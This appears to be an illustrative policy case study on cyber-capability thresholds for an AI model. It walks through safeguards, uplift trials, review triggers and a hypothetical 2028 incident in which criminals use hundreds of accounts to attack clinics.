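| Access condition | One account, with the safeguard off | Same | Adds hundreds of accounts at once |
| Probability, if such a model is available without the safeguard | 20% that novices break into ten or more organisations | 5% | 5% for novices, and 30% that criminals break into 50 or more |
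| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of June 2029 |
| Safeguard | Only vetted professionals can use the model to write exploits | Anyone can, but the developer bans abusers | Adds identity checks for heavy users and 60 days' early access for defenders |
| Review trigger | Six months, or a downloadable model with the same score | Six months, or three confirmed attacks | Three months, or one attack on ten organisations |

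Independent testers run the first trial with 80 people. Of the 40 who use the model, 18 take over the network, compared with 6 of the 40 who don't. The gain is 30 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 49, so the true gain could be below the limit. To handle uncertain results like this, the rule requires the safeguard unless a trial rules out a gain of 20 points. This trial doesn't rule that out, so the safeguard applies.

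In April 2027 another company publishes a model with the same score that anyone can download, which triggers a review. Because the comparison tools are fixed as of January, the new release does not make the first model count as harmless, but the case for restricting it is weaker now that criminals have an alternative. By December, investigators have found no break-ins of the kind forecast. The first model's safeguard can't explain their absence, because the downloadable model had no safeguard.

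One year without an incident is weak evidence against a 20% forecast, and the forecast still earns a good Brier score of 0.04. A second trial, in which staff defend the network, is more informative. In it, 4 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 3 of 40 succeed without it. The interval for the gain runs from about −10 to +15 percentage points, which rules out a gain of 20 points. The original measure had exaggerated what novices could do against a company with a security team, so the regulator changes the measure and relaxes the safeguard. If novices had done well against the defenders, the trial would have confirmed the need for the safeguard.

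The miss comes in September 2028, when a criminal group opens hundreds of accounts on a newer model that passed the revised test and breaks into 60 small clinics in a week. The threshold specified the wrong actor and the wrong access condition. The first revision also contributed because it dropped undefended networks from the test, and none of the clinics had security staff. The forecasters' Brier score would not reflect these errors, since nobody had made a forecast about experienced criminals.

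Cost is a better measure than success rate for such a group, because it could probably have broken into any one of the clinics without AI. If each break-in used to cost the group $2,000 in time and computing and now costs $250, the eightfold drop is well past the new limit. The regulator caps heavy use for 30 days while testers check that estimate, then adds the new test to the old one. It could instead restore the 2027 version, which might have stopped the attack, but that would also bring back needless restrictions on novices. Neither version protects the clinics from the model that anyone can download, so somebody also has to pay to fix their computers.
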